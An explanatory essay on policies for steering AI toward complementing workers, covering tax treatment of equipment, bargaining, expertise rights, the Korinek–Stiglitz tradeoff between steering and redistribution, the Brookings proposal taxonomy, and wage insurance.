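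The 2025 tax law did less to favor AI over workers than the accounting firm Elliott Davis suggests when it writes that American tax policy "now actively subsidizes the move from human labor to AI". If a firm had to spread its deduction evenly over five years and could earn 5 percent interest on the money, $100 of equipment would cost it about $80.91, rather than $79 with immediate deduction. That would close about a third of the gap with wages. Immediate deduction matters more to companies that buy robots or build data centres than to an office that subscribes to an AI agent, because the office can deduct its monthly fee as an ordinary expense anyway.

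The Tax Foundation, which favours immediate deduction, says studies have found that the policy helps businesses grow and hire more workers. It can do so even if it also encourages automation, because a firm with cheaper equipment may expand.

Equal taxation would change a firm's decision only when people and machines cost about the same. In one experiment on office tasks, AI agents cost at most a tenth as much as freelancers, so removing a 7.65 percent payroll tax wouldn't make the freelancers cheaper. It also wouldn't save the technician's job, which costs the firm $40.50 even without payroll tax, compared with $36 for the machine. The government would also have to replace the lost revenue, which pays for Social Security and Medicare.

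A tax on machines could go further, since a rate of just over 12.5 percent would make the $36 machine more expensive than the technician. But it would also stop another firm from replacing a worker whose $30 wage includes no rent with a $27 machine, even though that would save $3 and waste nothing. To tax only harmful automation, officials would have to know how much of each job's wage is rent.

### Bargaining over how employers use AI

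The firm and the technician could both do better than with the machine by agreeing on a wage between $30 and $36, which is less than the machine costs and more than the technician would earn in the next job. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the waste disappears in models where workers and firms bargain efficiently over both employment and pay. Bargaining over pay alone can make matters worse, because it creates a rent that the employer is free to eliminate by automating.

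This is a better argument for bargaining over AI than Acemoglu and colleagues' main one, that AI will affect all workers and they lack a say in it. But it has limits. An employer who pays a premium to motivate people would lose that motivation by cutting the premium. And a firm whose machine costs $5 an hour has no reason to match the $30 an hour a technician could earn elsewhere.

Union leaders usually ask for more modest measures. In *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table*, Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes (2025) call for employers to commit to giving notice, consulting workers and sharing information about AI. Christy Hoffman leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Notice gives people time to look for other work, but it doesn't let them refuse an AI system. Hollywood screenwriters won stronger protection in 2023, after a long strike.

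Most American workers can't follow the screenwriters' example because they have no union. Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to one, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), and the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be the least unionised. A law could require employers to consult elected representatives even where there is no union. But conflict with a union can also encourage automation. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers who want to weaken a union may avoid any tool that makes its members more essential.

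### Rights over expertise

AI companies train their models on articles, pictures, music and videos, often without paying the people who made them. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the early days of online music piracy, when technology changed faster than the law and creators bore the cost. They reject the view that creators deserve nothing when a machine learns from their work and may then compete with them, though they don't regard all AI training as theft.

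Few workers would willingly train their own replacement, but a firm can record how its best staff work and train AI on the records. Employees who expect this have less reason to develop expertise or share it. Several American states have considered bills to stop employers from requiring workers to train AI on their voice, likeness, art or music.

Stronger copyright would do little for most employees, because under American law an employer usually owns what its staff write at work. Workers would need a new right, and it would be hard to define. Schneider Electric's fault-finding software, one of the paper's examples of helpful AI, relies on problems that experienced electricians documented. If those electricians could refuse to let the company use their records, they could deprive junior colleagues of the tool. A right to payment would do less damage than a right to refuse, but somebody would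 have to decide how much one electrician's notes contributed to a model trained on thousands of cases.

### When steering beats redistribution

A government could also leave the technology alone and tax the people who profit from it to help those who lose. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) conclude that whether this is the better choice depends on how much a society wastes when it redistributes money, for example because high taxes discourage people from working.

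Suppose technology A produces $1,000, split equally between workers and owners. Technology B produces $960, of which workers get $600. The table shows what happens if the government wants workers to have $600.

| | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A, no redistribution | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Technology A, redistribution without waste | $600 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Technology A, redistribution that wastes 40% | $600 | $333 | $933 |
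| Technology B, no redistribution | $600 | $360 | $960 |

If redistribution wastes nothing, the government should choose technology A and share the proceeds. If it wastes 40 percent of what it collects, everyone does at least as well with technology B. In this example, steering is better when the waste exceeds about 29 percent. The case for steering is stronger in countries with weaker safety nets.

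Steering involves a tradeoff between wages and output in this model. In one version, robots and people do identical work, so no firm pays a person more than a robot costs. If a robot costs $20 an hour, a $5 tax on robots raises wages to $25 as long as firms still use some robots, but output falls because they use fewer.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology makes labour less valuable. Beyond some point it works less well, and policy should shift towards redistribution. If labour's value keeps falling, they argue, innovators should aim to improve people's lives directly instead of making them more productive workers. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests a universal income that starts small and grows automatically with income from sources other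 than labour. He thinks steering gives society time to build such institutions.

### Can a government recognise pro-worker AI?

In July 2026, hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed a statement calling for policies to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", according to the Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson signed it. The organisers included Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal, who had earlier disagreed with Brynjolfsson, arguing that automation can open jobs to more people. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

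The comparison offers little reassurance to workers who lose their livelihoods, as handloom weavers did. Governments also inevitably influence AI because they pay for much of health care and education and already tax labour and equipment differently. But Cochrane's doubt about what policymakers know is harder to answer.

Tadepalli makes the same objection more precisely, arguing that nobody can certify a tool as good for workers without knowing how it will change the organisation of the economy. If a research agency had offered a prize for AI that helps patent examiners, it could not have said whether the patent office's search tool deserved to win, because that depends on whether the office later employs fewer examiners.

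People who favour steering would judge the same product differently. One of Korinek's examples of AI that helps workers is an augmented-reality device that gives less-skilled people step-by-step instructions for complex tasks. It closely resembles the Aviation Maintenance Automator, a hypothetical product that Acemoglu and colleagues use to illustrate how AI can make a skilled trade worthless. The disagreement is partly about values. Korinek's criteria include whether the affected workers are already well off, so a gain for a low-paid newcomer can outweigh a mechanic's loss. A regulator would have to decide whose gains count for more before testing any product.

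A public buyer could avoid some of these problems by specifying how a product works instead of how it affects the labour market. It can check whether a teaching tool gives pupils hints or answers, and whether hospital software lets managers see a nurse's mistakes. It could also introduce software in some hospitals before others, measure pay, staffing and skills, and make part of the supplier's fee depend on the results. But the supplier might have replaced the AI model by the time the results arrived.

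Tadepalli considers taxes, competition policy, worker voice, expertise rights and licensing more coherent than attempts to pick technologies, but he calls them redistribution under another name. He is largely right about payments to creators, which move money from one group to another. He is wrong about any measure that prevents automation like the technician's machine, because stopping that machine would make the economy as a whole $6 an hour better off. But none of the nine directions applies only to automation of this kind.

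Policies to steer AI can also fail if other countries don't adopt them. Opponents of regulation in the United States often warn that it could make the country lose its lead over China. The risk varies by industry, because a company can move call-centre work to a country that allows full automation, but hospitals and schools can't move their wards and classrooms abroad. This is another reason to begin with health care and education.

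### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings sorts proposals by what they are supposed to achieve. The table gives its four types, with examples and their status in June 2026.

| Type | Aim | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow automation without discouraging the use of AI in general | Human judgement in sensitive decisions; bans on AI in place of certain professionals | Laws in several states |
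| Steers | Influence what employers buy and what workers train for | Taxing firms that replace people, or refusing them subsidies | Bills in New York |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | A right to retraining; wage insurance | Bills in New Jersey; a proposal by Anthropic |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth | A shorter working week; a public wealth fund | Trials of a four-day week abroad; proposals |

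The laws that states have passed mostly restrict the use of AI. In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California law defines community college faculty as human. California also passed a law in 2024 that requires human judgement where algorithms help to make sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. States with different politics have since adopted versions of that law.

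Some of these laws aim to protect the public more than jobs. They also may not keep people in control, because a rule that a person must make the final decision doesn't guarantee that the person has time to check the AI's recommendation or the authority to reject it. Laws that reserve work for licensed professionals also conflict with the idea of letting less-trained people do more with AI.

None of these brakes makes AI better at extending people's skill, which is the purpose of steering. Brookings lists pro-worker purchasing among ideas for future action and describes Washington as mostly deadlocked over AI and jobs. Federal tax law has moved away from what Acemoglu and colleagues want. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) says the 2025 act restored full immediate deduction for equipment and other short-lived assets, and Congress made no matching cut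 in payroll tax.

Brookings reports no measured effect of any of the new state laws on employment or pay. Researchers could start by comparing staffing, pay and course fees at Illinois community colleges with those at colleges in neighbouring states. Trials of a four-day week have had encouraging results for productivity and well-being, but they didn't test it as a response to AI.

### Supporting displaced workers directly

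A government that pays people after they lose income doesn't need to predict which technology will harm them. If an app makes bank branches unnecessary, a cashier can claim support even though nobody classified the app as automation. Firms also remain free to adopt whatever technology is most productive.

Wage insurance, which Anthropic has proposed in some form, replaces part of the lost wages when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half of the technician's loss, it would pay $5.25 an hour on top of the new $30 wage. The technician would still lose the other $5.25 an hour, along with the value of skills that may have taken years to learn. The payment also wouldn't stop the firm from buying a machine that lowers total output.

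Brookings says the United States spends little on training by international standards and gets a poor return. It says new support may have to be much more effective than the programmes set up decades ago for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. It points to Denmark, where employers can hire and fire fairly easily but unemployed people receive generous benefits and active help to find work. Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power also applies, since people who depend on payments have little leverage if a later government cuts them.

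A more immediate problem is that insurance covers a loss, but employers have mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people, so many of those affected so far never had the job. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure and often no claim to unemployment benefit. Publicly funded apprenticeships would reach these graduates, and Brookings finds support for them in both Democratic-run and Republican-run states. Apprentices also gain the practical knowledge that AI seems to have more trouble replacing, provided that some employers still have simple work for beginners.
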